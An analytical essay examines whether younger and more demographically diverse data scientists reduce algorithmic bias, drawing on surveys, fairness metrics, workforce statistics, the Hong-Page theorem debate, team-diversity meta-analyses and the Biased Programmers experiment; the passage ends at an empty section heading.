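# Do younger and more diverse data scientists reduce bias in AI systems?

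## The claim about younger and more diverse data scientists, and the terms it uses

Algorithmic bias is systematic error or disadvantage in a model's outputs that falls more heavily on one group than on another. A speech recogniser is biased if it makes mistakes with women's speech more often than with men's, and a lending model is biased if it rejects creditworthy applicants from one district more often than equally creditworthy applicants from another. People choose the data, write the software and approve the release, so a common proposal for reducing bias is to change who those people are. Companies, international bodies and campaigners argue for bringing more women and more members of ethnic minorities into AI work, and some writers add that the generation now entering the profession will bring the change.

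In *How Gen Z Can Fix AI's Ethics Problem*, a short article for the technology site Built In, Peter Wang (2020) argued that data scientists from Generation Z (people born from about 1997 onwards) are well suited to tackle bias in AI. Wang co-founded the data science software company Anaconda, and he opened with its survey of 1,592 people. In that survey, 27% named the social impacts of bias in data and models as the biggest problem in AI and machine learning, and 39% said their organisation had no plans for any fairness or bias measures.

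For its *2020 State of Data Science* survey (2020), Anaconda recruited 2,360 people through social media and its own email list, with a prize draw as an incentive, so the respondents are a sample of people who already knew the company, not of data scientists in general. The 27% comes from 1,592 answers. The 39% comes from a separate question that 1,216 people answered; a further 24% of them did not know what their organisation planned, and 15% said it already had a fairness solution in place. Only 9% of all respondents belonged to Generation Z, and the published results do not break either answer down by age, so they cannot show whether younger respondents worried more about bias than older ones. There is weak evidence that they did not, since only 18% of the students in the sample said they were learning AI ethics.

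When Anaconda (2021) repeated the survey a year later, the share naming bias as the biggest problem had risen to 31%, and the share reporting no fairness plans had fallen to 30%. But the share with a solution in place was 10%, lower than the year before. The samples differ, so the drop may mean little, though it at least suggests that concern about bias can grow without leading to many solutions.

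Wang's case for Generation Z rests on values and demographics. He cited a poll by Deloitte and the Network of Executive Women in which 77% said it was important to work for an organisation that shared their values, and a Monster poll in which 74% said work should provide a purpose as well as a paycheck. He added that the generation was on track to be the most diverse and best educated in American history. None of this is evidence about performance, since a person can want ethical work and still train a biased model. Wang also gave no matching figures for older workers, who may want the same things. His claim depends on early-career data scientists feeling free to raise concerns and knowing that leaders will back them, and much of the article advises executives on how to arrange that.

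The broader claim about diversity has more institutional support. The World Economic Forum (2021) called diverse teams one of the more effective ways to address bias in AI, and counted ethnicity, gender, age, skills and experience as diversity. In February 2026, UN Women said that the gender gap among developers helps build bias into the technology (Women Entrepreneurs Review, *UN Women Warns Gender Gap in AI is Hardwiring Bias into Tech*, 2026). Ulnicane (2024) examined four high-profile reports on AI and overlapping forms of disadvantage, and found that they describe a vicious cycle in which largely white and male developers build their own biases into their tools. According to the reports, earlier diversity initiatives had not worked, and culture and power need attention as well as headcounts.

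### Four claims that need separate tests

"Diversity" has at least two meanings here. Demographic diversity is variety within a team in attributes such as gender, ethnicity, age or disability. Cognitive diversity is variety in knowledge, skills and ways of approaching a problem. The World Economic Forum's list doesn't separate the two, but a team can gain one without the other. For example, five men and women of different ethnicities who took the same degree may approach a dataset in much the same way.

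The people in question vary too. Wang wrote about data scientists, while others mean anyone in AI. The useful general word is practitioner, meaning anyone whose work shapes a model, including engineers, designers, testers and product managers. With those terms fixed, the popular argument comes apart into four claims:

1. Individual practitioners from under-represented groups build less biased models than other practitioners do.
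2. Demographically diverse teams build less biased models than homogeneous teams do.
3. Demographically diverse teams notice more of the bias in a model, whoever built it.
4. Younger people do one or more of these things better than older people.

To test the claim about individuals, a researcher can give many engineers the same task and compare the errors of the models they produce, as one field experiment has done. Testing the claim about teams requires comparing whole teams, which is far more expensive. To test the claim about noticing faults, a researcher can record how many faults people find and of what kind, without asking them to build anything.

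Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. Even if women and men build equally biased models when working alone, a mixed team might do better if its members make different mistakes. A mixed team might also notice a fault in a model, and its managers might decide to ship it anyway. Whether anyone corrects the faults a team notices depends on who has the time and authority for fairness work, which means looking for, measuring, reporting and correcting algorithmic bias inside an organisation.

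The claim about youth is also ambiguous, because "younger" can refer to age, generation or career stage. Anaconda's Generation Z respondents were 18 to 22 in early 2020 and are in their mid to late twenties in 2026. Any advantage they have in reducing bias will fade if it comes from being young, but last if it comes from their generation. If it comes from recent training, a 45-year-old who has just changed careers should have it too. Early-career practitioners are people in roughly their first five years of the work, so they include this career changer, although most are young.

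### Where bias enters, and who controls it

Bias can enter an AI system long before or long after anyone trains a model. Bano and Zowghi (2026), who work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, argue that technical fixes too often treat bias as a property of the model, when much of it starts outside the system, in human decisions about what data to collect, how to label it and which safeguards to build. For example, a company that wants software to rank job applicants could introduce bias at each of these stages.

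The company first has to choose what the model will predict. It wants "good hires", but a model can only predict something measurable, such as performance ratings or whether a person stayed for two years. If women have been leaving because the firm treats parents badly, a model that predicts length of stay will give women lower scores. Executives and product managers usually make this choice. A data scientist may advise on it, and in a small company may make it alone.

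The model then needs data, normally the records of past applicants. If few came from one group, the model can learn little about what success looks like in that group. The data scientist rarely chose what the company recorded ten years ago, but can look for gaps, give scarce records more weight or ask for money to collect more.

Someone must also supply the labels, the "right answers" the model learns from. Here they may be managers' old ratings, which include those managers' prejudices. In other projects they come from annotators, people who label data or rate model outputs for training or testing. A data scientist may write the annotators' instructions and decide what to do when annotators disagree, but other people do most of the labelling.

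Data scientists have the most control when building the model. Their choices include which facts about an applicant to use, what kind of error to minimise and how high a score an applicant needs. Even if they delete the gender field, a career break or the name of a women's college can give the model much of the same information. A model built to minimise the average error can score well overall while doing badly on a small group, because the larger group counts for more in the average.

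Testing involves deciding which groups to compare and by what measure. Data scientists often run these tests, but they need to know each applicant's group, and a company may not have that information or may not let them use it. After deployment, people who had no part in building the system use it. A recruiter may read only the top ten names, or a subsidiary may use the model in a country for which it has no data. Managers and customers make most of the decisions about deployment, including what happens after a complaint.

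Anaconda's 2020 survey gives a rough idea of what data scientists' own work covers. Respondents spent almost half their time loading and cleaning data, 11% choosing models, 12% training and scoring them, and 11% deploying them. Anaconda did not list framing the problem among the tasks, so the survey doesn't show how often data scientists do it. Still, if these proportions are typical, replacing one set of data scientists with another would mostly affect how teams prepare data and build models, and would do much less about a badly chosen target or a careless customer.

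### Three measures that can disagree

To say that one team's model is "less biased" than another's, a researcher has to pick a measure. Three common ones are simple fractions, calculated separately for each group:

- The selection rate is the share of all applicants whom the model selects.
- The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants whom it selects.
- The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects.

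Suppose that 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and that 500 in each group are qualified. The model selects 400 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants from group A, and 300 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants from group B.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 500 of 1,000 = 50% | 400 of 1,000 = 40% | 10 points |
| True positive rate | 400 of 500 = 80% | 300 of 500 = 60% | 20 points |
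| False positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 100 of 500 = 20% | none |

A tester who compared only false positive rates would report no problem, while one who compared selection rates would report a moderate gap. A tester who looked at qualified applicants would find that the model rejects 40% of them in group B and 20% in group A. If a team published only the model's overall accuracy of 75%, the figure would be correct but would not show the difference between the groups.

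Closing one gap can open another. If the team lowers the passing score for group B until the model selects 100 more people, of whom 60 are qualified and 40 are not, the selection rates match at 50%. But group B's true positive rate is 72%, still below group A's 80%, and its false positive rate has risen to 28%. Fairness is harder to judge when the groups differ in how many members are qualified. If only 250 of group B's 1,000 applicants were qualified, a model with the same 80% and 20% rates for both groups would select 50% of group A and 35% of group B. Whether that is unfair depends on why fewer people in group B count as qualified, which a formula can't determine. The label "qualified" may also come from the biased ratings described above, in which case an equal true positive rate is weak evidence of fairness.

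Comparing one attribute at a time can also mislead. Bano and Zowghi warn that a system may look fair on each attribute and still disadvantage people with a particular combination of attributes. For example, a model might receive 100 applications each from older men, younger men, older women and younger women, and select 70, 30, 30 and 70 respectively. The selection rate would be 50% for men, women, older applicants and younger applicants, but only 30% for older women.

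Two studies of diverse teams could reach opposite conclusions about similar models only because they measured different things, so comparing their results requires knowing which measure each study used.

### Who builds AI now

Published figures for women's share of AI work vary, mostly because they cover different groups of people. WomenTech Network's *Women in AI Statistics 2026* (2026), a compilation of other organisations' data, lists headline figures from 14% to 35%, including one of 22% that dates from 2018.

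The broadest recent count, based on LinkedIn profiles, is in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compendium from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). The same report has a narrower count from the data firm Zeki, which covers people with visible AI output, such as research papers or new models, and excludes China. LinkedIn has also published hiring figures, which appear in Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026), and data on roughly 15,000 companies in 27 countries, which Carrier Management (2026) reported. The journalist Josie Cox gives more of the company data, including the definition of an AI company as one where at least a tenth of jobs are explicitly AI-related.

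| Who is in the count | Place and year | Women | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI professionals on LinkedIn | US, 2025 | 34.3% | Stanford HAI |
| AI authors and inventors | US, 2025 | 27.7% | Stanford HAI |
| New hires into AI roles | US, 2025 | 26% | Axios |
| New hires as "member of technical staff" | US, 2025 | 18% | Axios |
| AI roles at AI companies | 27 countries, published 2026 | 27% | Carrier Management |
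| AI roles at other companies | 27 countries, published 2026 | 31% | Carrier Management |
| Executive AI roles at AI companies | 27 countries, published 2026 | 13% | Cox |

"Member of technical staff" is a common title at the laboratories that build the most advanced models, so the 18% is probably the most informative figure here for those systems. According to Axios, women and men hold data annotation jobs in roughly equal numbers, but the median pay for that work is $51,000, against a median listed pay of $223,000 for members of technical staff. Women are therefore much scarcer in the jobs with more influence over the model than in labelling. Wang's argument also needs a diverse generation to produce a diverse profession, but this does not happen automatically. Women hold only 29% of entry-level AI jobs at AI companies.

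Sources disagree about whether the gender gap is narrowing. Stanford HAI describes the gender ratios on LinkedIn as mostly flat since 2016, while the World Economic Forum's *Gender Parity in the Intelligent Age* (2025), also using LinkedIn data, reports that the gap has narrowed in 74 of 75 economies since 2018. Both can be right, since a gain of a point or two narrows the gap but is hard to see on a chart. The Forum also suggests that women under-report their AI skills, which would make counts based on their profiles too low. Women's share of core technical roles may be falling. WomenTech Network cites LinkedIn figures showing that their share of "member of technical staff" roles fell from 23% in 2021 to 19% by May 2026.

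Ethnicity is much harder to measure, and none of the counts above covers it. The closest official American source is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, which gives the shares of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic workers by occupation for 2025. The bureau does not treat AI work as a separate occupation, and it prints no percentages for occupations with fewer than about 50,000 workers. Its figures can therefore show the ethnic make-up of computing jobs in general, but not of the teams that build AI.

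## How the make-up of a team could change a model's errors

A practitioner's gender or ethnicity can affect a model only by changing a decision, such as what the model predicts, which data it learns from or which faults someone looks for. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, 2021) reviews research from philosophy, psychology and the study of organisations, and describes two ways this might happen. In the cognitive pathway, people with different backgrounds bring different knowledge and skills. The other pathway is information elaboration, in which the members of a group share, question and combine what they know. A mixed group may do this more thoroughly than a uniform group, even if both know the same things.

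### Different knowledge, or better use of the same knowledge

The cognitive pathway depends on a task requiring more knowledge than any one person has. People with similar backgrounds tend to have similar gaps in their knowledge, so a team gains little by adding another of them. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga give the example of software that advises students on which courses to take. Part of an adviser's job is prediction, but a human counsellor also helps students find interests they would not have thought of and supports them when they are anxious. This may matter most to students who are the first in their family to attend university. A team that includes counsellors and student advocates is more likely to realise that the software can't do this part of the job.

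The useful knowledge in that example comes from people's work, not directly from their gender or ethnicity. Demographic diversity helps through the cognitive pathway only as far as it brings in knowledge relevant to the task. Kuhlman, Jackson and Chunara (2020), in *No computation without representation*, argue that in computing it often does. They write that a team that differs from its product's users has blind spots, and may not think about how an image-processing system will handle skin colours unlike the team's own. The argument is plausible, but they infer the cause from known failures, and nobody can observe what a more diverse team would have built instead.

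Another pathway is information elaboration, in which team members share and discuss what they know. People tend to assume that colleagues who resemble them know the same things, so members of a uniform group may leave out facts that others lack. They also feel pressure to agree, and they react worse to dissent from someone like them than from someone different. Because they trust each other more, they check less and may settle on an answer too early. Visible differences weaken these habits, since people who expect others to think differently are more likely to spell out what they know. Even five graduates of different ethnicities who took the same degree could benefit, but only if they discuss the work rather than just pass it down a line.

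According to Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, experiments have found that mixed groups reach correct answers more often but feel less comfortable and less certain while doing so. A manager who judged teams by how smoothly their meetings went could therefore pick the less accurate one. Over months or years, the discomfort can also damage the work, for example if the dominant members push the newcomers out. Newcomers may also get little credit for good ideas. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite a study of three decades of American doctoral dissertations, which found that students from under-represented groups were more likely to produce innovative work, but their innovations were less likely to earn them academic jobs.

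Fazelpour and De-Arteaga argue that diversity is more likely to help when tasks are complex or open-ended, members have roughly equal standing, the team is open to social differences, and leaders support people from marginalised groups. People have few chances to use their differences when a task consists of prescribed steps. For example, deciding what a hiring model should predict is open-ended, but training it on fixed data to minimise a fixed measure of error is not. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga therefore object to treating an experiment in which engineers worked alone on a fixed task as evidence against diverse teams. They also warn that a company may set people from under-represented groups up to fail if it simply adds a few of them and waits for performance to improve.

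### Three ways to count a team as diverse

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga distinguish three concepts of demographic diversity, which can rank the same teams differently:

- A team is diverse in the balanced sense (they call it egalitarian) if it has similar numbers from each group.
- It is diverse in the representative sense if its proportions match those of some reference population, such as a country or a product's users.
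- In the weighted sense (their word is normic), people from groups that society has excluded count for more, and members of the dominant group count for less.

Suppose that group P makes up 40% of a country and groups Q, R and S make up 20% each, and that P has long held most positions of power and kept S out of them. One team of twenty has twelve members from P, four each from Q and R, and none from S. A second team of twenty has twelve members from S, four each from Q and R, and none from P. The two teams are equally balanced. The first is more representative, because replacing four members would make it match the country, while the second would need eight replacements. But the second is more diverse in the weighted sense.

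The right concept depends on the purpose. For a public meeting about a new government system, matching the population may be enough. For deliberations about software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, Fazelpour and De-Arteaga argue that justice can require giving Black, Latinx and Indigenous Americans a larger share of the seats than their share of the population, because the criminal justice system has harmed them disproportionately.

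A common measure of team diversity is the Blau index, which is the chance that two members picked at random (with the same person allowed twice) belong to different groups. It measures how evenly a team is split between groups, so a team of eight men and two women scores 0.32, the same as a team of eight women and two men. The difference between these teams matters if male developers overlook harms to women, but a study that relies on the index treats them as the same.

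### Why membership of a group is not enough

The weighted concept draws on standpoint theory, a body of work in feminist philosophy that starts from the idea that what people know depends partly on their place in society. Standpoint theorists add that, in some contexts, members of marginalised groups can understand an institution better than the people it favours. For example, customers whom a bank has repeatedly turned down may know more than its managers about how staff apply the lending rules.

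These theorists do not claim that belonging to a group brings insight by itself. They distinguish a perspective, which a person has simply by occupying a social position, from a standpoint, which a person develops by actively engaging with the issue. A rejected borrower might develop a standpoint by comparing cases with other borrowers or by campaigning for different rules. Group membership makes developing one more likely but does not guarantee it. The theorists insist on the distinction to avoid claiming that all women, or all members of an ethnic group, think alike. They also treat it as an empirical question whether a particular standpoint helps with a particular task.

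Standpoint theory therefore gives little support to the idea that hiring any woman will make a model fairer, and more to hiring people who have both lived with a problem and worked on it. Researchers who record only practitioners' gender or ethnicity could miss any benefit from such hires, because their averages mix people who have worked on the problem with people who haven't.

### What averaging two models can remove

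The cognitive pathway has a close parallel in machine learning, where practitioners often combine several models into an "ensemble" because different models make different mistakes. Suppose two practitioners each build a model that scores job applicants, and the company averages the two scores. How much averaging improves accuracy depends on the error correlation, the degree to which the two models err on the same cases and in the same direction.

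Define a model's error as the number of points by which its score falls below the score that the applicant deserves. Suppose that, for applicants from one group, each model's errors have an average of *b* and a variance of *s*², and that the correlation between the two models' errors is *r*. The average of the two scores then has:

- an average error of (*b* + *b*)/2, which is still *b*
- a variance of (*s*² + *s*² + 2*rs*²)/4, which simplifies to *s*²(1 + *r*)/2

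The expected squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance:

*b*² + *s*²(1 + *r*)/2

If *b* is 4 and *s* is 10, one model has an expected squared error of 16 + 100 = 116. Averaging two models reduces this to 96 if the correlation between their errors is 0.6, and to 76 if it is 0.2. So if people from different groups build models with less correlated errors, a company can gain by combining their models even if neither group builds better models. One field experiment with engineers has measured whether errors are less correlated across groups.

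In each of these results, 16 of the total comes from *b*, which statisticians call bias. It becomes algorithmic bias when it differs between groups. Suppose both models score group B's applicants 4 points too low on average, but are right on average about group A's. Averaging the two models makes the scores more accurate for both groups, but group B's are still 4 points too low on average. Adding more models doesn't remove that gap. Even with an unlimited number of models, the expected squared error falls only to *b*² + *rs*². When *r* is 0.6 that is 76, so any number of fairly similar models can do no better than two models with a correlation of 0.2.

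Averaging the scores of models built by different people reduces a group's disadvantage only if the models have different systematic errors. If one model scored group B 4 points too low and the other scored it 4 points too high, the average would be right. But two models trained on the same prejudiced ratings will probably share a bias, whoever builds them. Many teams also release a single model, in which case the diversity of the team can affect the model only through discussion among its members.

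### The theorem that diversity beats ability

A bolder claim is that a diverse group can outperform a group of more able people. Hong and Page (2004) stated this claim mathematically in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Page later used similar logic in *Making the Difference* to argue that corporate spending on diversity makes business sense.

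Hong and Page started with a simulation in which simple search programs looked for high values among 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each program had three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checked the points that many places ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its steps helped. The next program in the group then continued from that point, and the group stopped when no member could improve the result. Over 50 trials, the ten individually best programs reached an average of 92.56 as a group, while ten randomly chosen programs reached 94.53. The best programs used similar steps, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. The randomly chosen programs were also not much worse individually, since in one typical run the best program scored 87.3 by itself and the worst scored 84.3.

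They then proved a theorem about a pool of problem solvers that meets four conditions:

1. A solver never makes a solution worse, and gains nothing from a second attempt at it.
2. No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
3. Whenever a solution is not the best one, some solver in the pool can change it.
4. One solver has a higher average performance than all the others.

Under these conditions, at some group sizes, a random group of solvers outperforms a group of the same size made up of the best solvers from a larger random draw. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example that meets the conditions, with four possible solutions and three solvers.

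| Starting solution | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | moves to b | stays | moves to b |
| b | 0.50 | stays | moves to c | stays |
| c | 0.75 | moves to d | stays | stays |
| d | 1.00 | stays | stays | stays |

Averaged over the four starting points, solver 1 ends with a value of 0.75 and the other two with 0.69 each. Ten copies of solver 1 still score only 0.75, because they all stop at b when they start from a. Solvers 2 and 3 together score 0.81, more than any number of copies of solver 1, though each is weaker alone. Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach d. But solvers 1 and 3 together score 0.75, the same as solver 1 alone, because solver 1 can do everything solver 3 can. A new member helps only by making progress where the others get stuck. Romaniega concludes that the theorem depends on having someone more able at those points, not on diversity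 as such.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson published a harsher critique, *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, in 2014. She pointed out that the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it, because they left out the assumption that no two solutions have the same value. Even with that assumption added, she considered the theorem trivial, because all the solvers together always find the best solution and no solver does so alone, so the whole pool must beat the best individual.

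The group of "best performers" amounts to one individual because the proof allows unlimited copies of each solver. Thompson illustrated this with a die that picks among six solvers. Fifty rolls will almost certainly pick every solver at least once, which gives a random group that never fails. Selecting the fifty best performers from 10,000 rolls, however, gives fifty copies of the same solver. Real high performers differ from one another, so an employer that hired its fifty best applicants would not get fifty copies of one person.

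Thompson also reran the simulation with groups that had the highest possible diversity score. If diversity had caused the random group's success, these groups should have done even better, but they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She thought the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about.

Some of this criticism can be answered. Hong and Page's original paper noted that the top performers are identical only in the simplified version of the proof and are merely similar in the general version. The test with maximally diverse groups used the original paper's crude diversity score, which compares step sizes position by position. A program with steps of 5, 6 and 9 therefore counts as completely different from one with steps of 9, 5 and 6, although both check the same distances. A group could get the top score even if its programs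 checked only a few distances between them.

Other defenders of the theorem also concentrated on the simulation. Romaniega returned to the mathematics in reply, and proved a theorem of the same general form, without copies, in which ability outweighs diversity. The result also depends on the type of problem. Neighbouring points on Hong and Page's circle have unrelated values. When values change more smoothly from point to point, expertise is more useful, and groups of the best performers can beat diverse groups. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication of Hong and Page's models, is probably right that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when.

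Even a sound version of the theorem would have little bearing on demographic diversity. Hong and Page modelled differences in how people approach problems, and warned that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and less trust. The theorem also requires all solvers to agree on which of two solutions is better. Practitioners who disagree about whether to equalise selection rates or true positive rates do not meet that condition.

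### What studies of real teams have found

The most comprehensive recent test is *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis that combined 2,638 results from 615 reports in many countries and languages. It separated demographic diversity from cognitive diversity (mostly education, with some work on personality and values) and from job-related diversity (mostly job function and length of service). The researchers had decided in advance to call any correlation below 0.1 insubstantial, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

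| Type of diversity | Results | Average correlation with performance | Range expected to cover 80% of true correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 1,105 | 0.014 | −0.18 to 0.21 |
| Cognitive | 747 | 0.020 | −0.17 to 0.21 |
| Job-related | 786 | 0.042 | −0.15 to 0.23 |

An average correlation of 0.014 between demographic diversity and team performance is close to zero. If both follow a bell curve, the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams would perform better about 50.4% of the time. Gender diversity had a tiny positive association with performance, while age and ethnic diversity had no reliable association. The 0.014 average may itself be too high, because significant negative results for demographic diversity seemed to be published only about a third as often as expected.

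Demographic diversity goes with noticeably better performance in some circumstances and noticeably worse performance in others, as the ranges in the table show. Wallrich and colleagues could explain only a little of this variation. The link between diversity and performance was more positive in complex tasks for cognitive and job-related diversity, as Fazelpour and De-Arteaga would expect, but not for demographic diversity. For research and development teams, which are probably the closest match to AI teams, the correlation across all types of diversity was 0.058, compared with 0.020 for other teams. Most of that difference came from job-related diversity. The link was also somewhat more positive in countries with less hierarchical cultures, which fits the condition about equal standing. Wallrich and colleagues could not test whether a supportive climate matters, because too few studies reported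 it.

These results do not settle whether diverse teams build fairer models. About 43% of the data concerned top management teams, and "performance" meant outcomes such as productivity, creativity or profit. A team that spent an extra month checking its model's errors on small groups might look worse by these measures. Still, the near-zero average effect counts against the claim that demographic diversity generally improves a team's work.

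*Diversity, Team Mechanisms, and Performance* (Reineke, Steinmetz and Isidor) tested more directly whether diversity improves performance by leading teams to share and discuss more information, using data from 218 non-experimental studies of 37,192 teams. Teams that shared and discussed more information performed better, with correlations of 0.34 for subjective ratings and 0.27 for objective measures. But teams with more gender or age diversity did not share more information, and more ethnically diverse teams shared slightly less. The result for ethnicity is tentative because it comes from only seven studies, with 389 teams.

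A 2024 meta-analysis by Traylor, Dinh and colleagues, covering 406 results from 38,304 teams, also found no support for a link between demographic diversity and information elaboration. It did find more social categorization in more diverse teams, with members sorting each other into "us" and "them". Reineke and colleagues had found no such link, but in their data, teams with more social categorization shared much less information.

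Social categorization might explain why a benefit seen in experiments disappears when results are averaged across many teams. According to the leading theory, a mixed team shares more information unless it splits into camps, and then it shares less. These effects could cancel out in the average. *Reviewing and Revisiting the Processes and Emergent States Underlying Team Diversity Effects* (Reinert, Buengeler and colleagues, 2025) examined 172 studies of diverse teams and found that researchers often cite this theory but rarely measure how information sharing and social categorization interact. The explanation could be right, but it fits positive, negative and null results equally well, so it needs sharper tests before anyone can rely on it.

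### From noticing a flaw to correcting it

An invented example shows how much depends on what happens after a team notices a flaw.

In a hypothetical example, three people review a model, and each has a 30% chance of spotting any given flaw. If they all spot the same flaws because they think alike, the team catches 30% of flaws. If they spot flaws independently, the chance that all three miss a given flaw is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the team catches 66%. Real teams will fall somewhere between these extremes. In the same example, reviewers in a weak organisation raise half of the flaws they notice, and managers act on 40% of those concerns. In a strong organisation, both figures are 90%.

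| | Reviewers think alike | Reviewers notice independently |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws noticed | 30% | 66% |
| Flaws fixed in the weak organisation | 6% | 13% |
| Flaws fixed in the strong organisation | 24% | 53% |

Replacing like-minded reviewers with independent ones more than doubles the share of flaws fixed in either organisation. However, the weak organisation fixes only 7 more flaws in every 100, while the strong one fixes 29 more. The weak organisation would gain more by keeping its like-minded reviewers and handling their concerns as the strong one does, which would raise its share of flaws fixed from 6% to 24%.

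The figures rest on the assumption that independent reviewers speak up as often as like-minded ones. A reviewer who sees something different may speak up less often if they are also the newest or least powerful person on the team. In the weak organisation, independent reviewers would lose their advantage if they raised only about 23% of the flaws they noticed instead of 50%.

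## Experiments with people who build models

Companies rarely have two engineers build the same model, so their records can't show whether a woman would have built a less biased one than a man. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) made that comparison in *Biased Programmers?* by giving about 400 machine learning engineers the same task. They varied the data and advice the engineers received and measured the bias in what each one built.

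### How the experiment worked

Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's scores in a maths test from biographical details like those on a job application. The data came from an international OECD survey of adult skills, in which a representative sample of adults took a standardised test. The programs made a total of 8.2 million predictions for 20,000 people who were not in the training data, and the researchers compared these with the real scores. Employers can rarely make this comparison because they never learn how well rejected applicants would have performed.

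Most of the engineers were attending a bootcamp at a large research university and did the task as graded homework. Half of these students had eight months' work experience or less, although 31% had worked as software engineers for a household-name company. The other 60 engineers were freelancers from an online platform, with a median of just over three years' experience. Of all the engineers, 71% were men. By ethnicity, 52% were East Asian, 28% white, 15% Indian and about 5% Black or Latino.

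The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four conditions:

1. The control group received a biased training sample.
2. A second group received a representative training sample.
3. A third group received the biased sample and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
4. A fourth group received the biased sample, the reminder and a short guide to correcting for unrepresentative data.

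Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) described the biased sample in a plan for the experiment, also called *Biased Programmers?*, which they filed in a public registry. The sample consisted of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths, and was biased against women. If a sample contains too few women with high scores, for example, a model trained on it will tend to predict lower scores for women than they achieve.

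The plan also varied the rewards. Students had to reach a certain accuracy to pass and could earn extra credit for doing so, and the researchers chose at random between two pass marks and two amounts of credit. Freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses. All these rewards depended on accuracy in a representative population, so engineers could gain by correcting for the biased sample. Some employers give engineers less reason to remove bias, because they test models on records from the same skewed source as the training data, and the same correction could make a model look less accurate on those records.

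The researchers had two ways of detecting bias. They could compare the predictions with the real scores, separately for women and men. They could also run a program twice on the same candidate, changing only the recorded gender. In symbols:

- error gap = average of (predicted score − real score) for women, minus the same average for men
- gender effect = score predicted when the record says "woman", minus score predicted when it says "man"

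A program can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. If it ignores gender but predicts low scores for people who have worked part time, changing a candidate's gender doesn't change the prediction, so the gender effect is zero. But if most part-time workers are women, and they do better in the test than the program predicts, women's predicted scores will be too low on average, which will appear in the error gap. Because the programs predicted scores and did not select anyone, the results don't include gaps in selection rates or true positive rates.

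### Better data, reminders and technical guidance

Cowgill and colleagues concluded that biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions, and that engineers with better data built less biased programs. About a third of this benefit came from the engineers' own behaviour. Those with representative data spent more hours on their programs and responded more strongly to the rewards. The researchers attribute this to the fact that an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good. An employer who pays for better data may therefore get more careful work as well.

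The simple reminder made the programs more accurate, mainly by reducing the variance of their errors rather than their bias. Predictions for women could therefore vary less and still be too low on average. A warning about bias may make people more careful without showing them how to fix the bias.

The guide was meant to show them how to correct for a skewed sample, and it explained the methods without jargon. One method gives each record a weight equal to its group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If women make up 50% of the population but 20% of the sample, each woman's record gets a weight of 2.5 and each man's a weight of 0.625. Another method creates artificial records for an underrepresented group by blending real ones. With either method, the engineer has to work out who is missing and why. If the sample is short of high-scoring women in particular, for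 example, giving every woman's record a weight of 2.5 only increases the influence of a misleading set of records.

Engineers who understood the guide did reduce bias. But most engineers who received it did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had noted in their plan that programmers might misunderstand, ignore or misapply new techniques. The success of those who understood the guide is weaker evidence than the comparisons between whole groups, because understanding was not randomly assigned. Those who understood it may have been more able engineers who would have done better anyway.

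### Engineers' gender, ethnicity and implicit bias

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased code than other engineers. They also gave the engineers an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise that measures how readily a person connects men with careers. Engineers with little implicit bias on this test did not write less biased code either. The researchers' public plan, filed months before the experiment ended, included a comparison of men with other engineers, so they are unlikely to have picked the gender result out of many after seeing the data.

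Failing to find a difference means little unless the experiment was large enough to find one. The researchers' four-page summary describes the results in words, without effect sizes or margins of error, but the size of the groups gives a rough idea. If each engineer has one bias score, the smallest difference between two groups that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, is about

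2.8 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of engineers in the two groups. The answer is in standard deviations, which measure how widely the engineers' bias scores are spread.

| Comparison | Approximate numbers | Smallest difference likely to show up |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men, all conditions | 116 and 284 | 0.31 standard deviations |
| Women and men, one condition | 29 and 71 | 0.62 standard deviations |
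| Black or Latino engineers and all others | 20 and 380 | 0.64 standard deviations |

The experiment would probably have detected a moderate difference between women and men, but could easily have missed a small one. It included only about 20 Black or Latino engineers, so it could have missed a fairly large difference between them and everyone else.

The result for minority engineers is hard to interpret for two more reasons. First, the summary doesn't define "minority". If it means everyone who wasn't white, it covers 72% of the engineers, most of them East Asian. Second, the experiment was about gender. The biased sample disadvantaged women, and the researchers changed only gender when they ran the programs twice. People who have experienced racial discrimination might be quicker to notice racial bias, but they had little chance to show it here.

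The result for women is more informative. The women could correct a bias against women and were rewarded for accuracy, but the researchers could not detect that they corrected it better than men did. This is evidence against the claim that individual practitioners from under-represented groups build less biased models, at least when someone else has set the task. The evidence is inconclusive because the women and men may have differed in experience or in other ways that affected their programs.

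### Correlated errors and a mistaken headline

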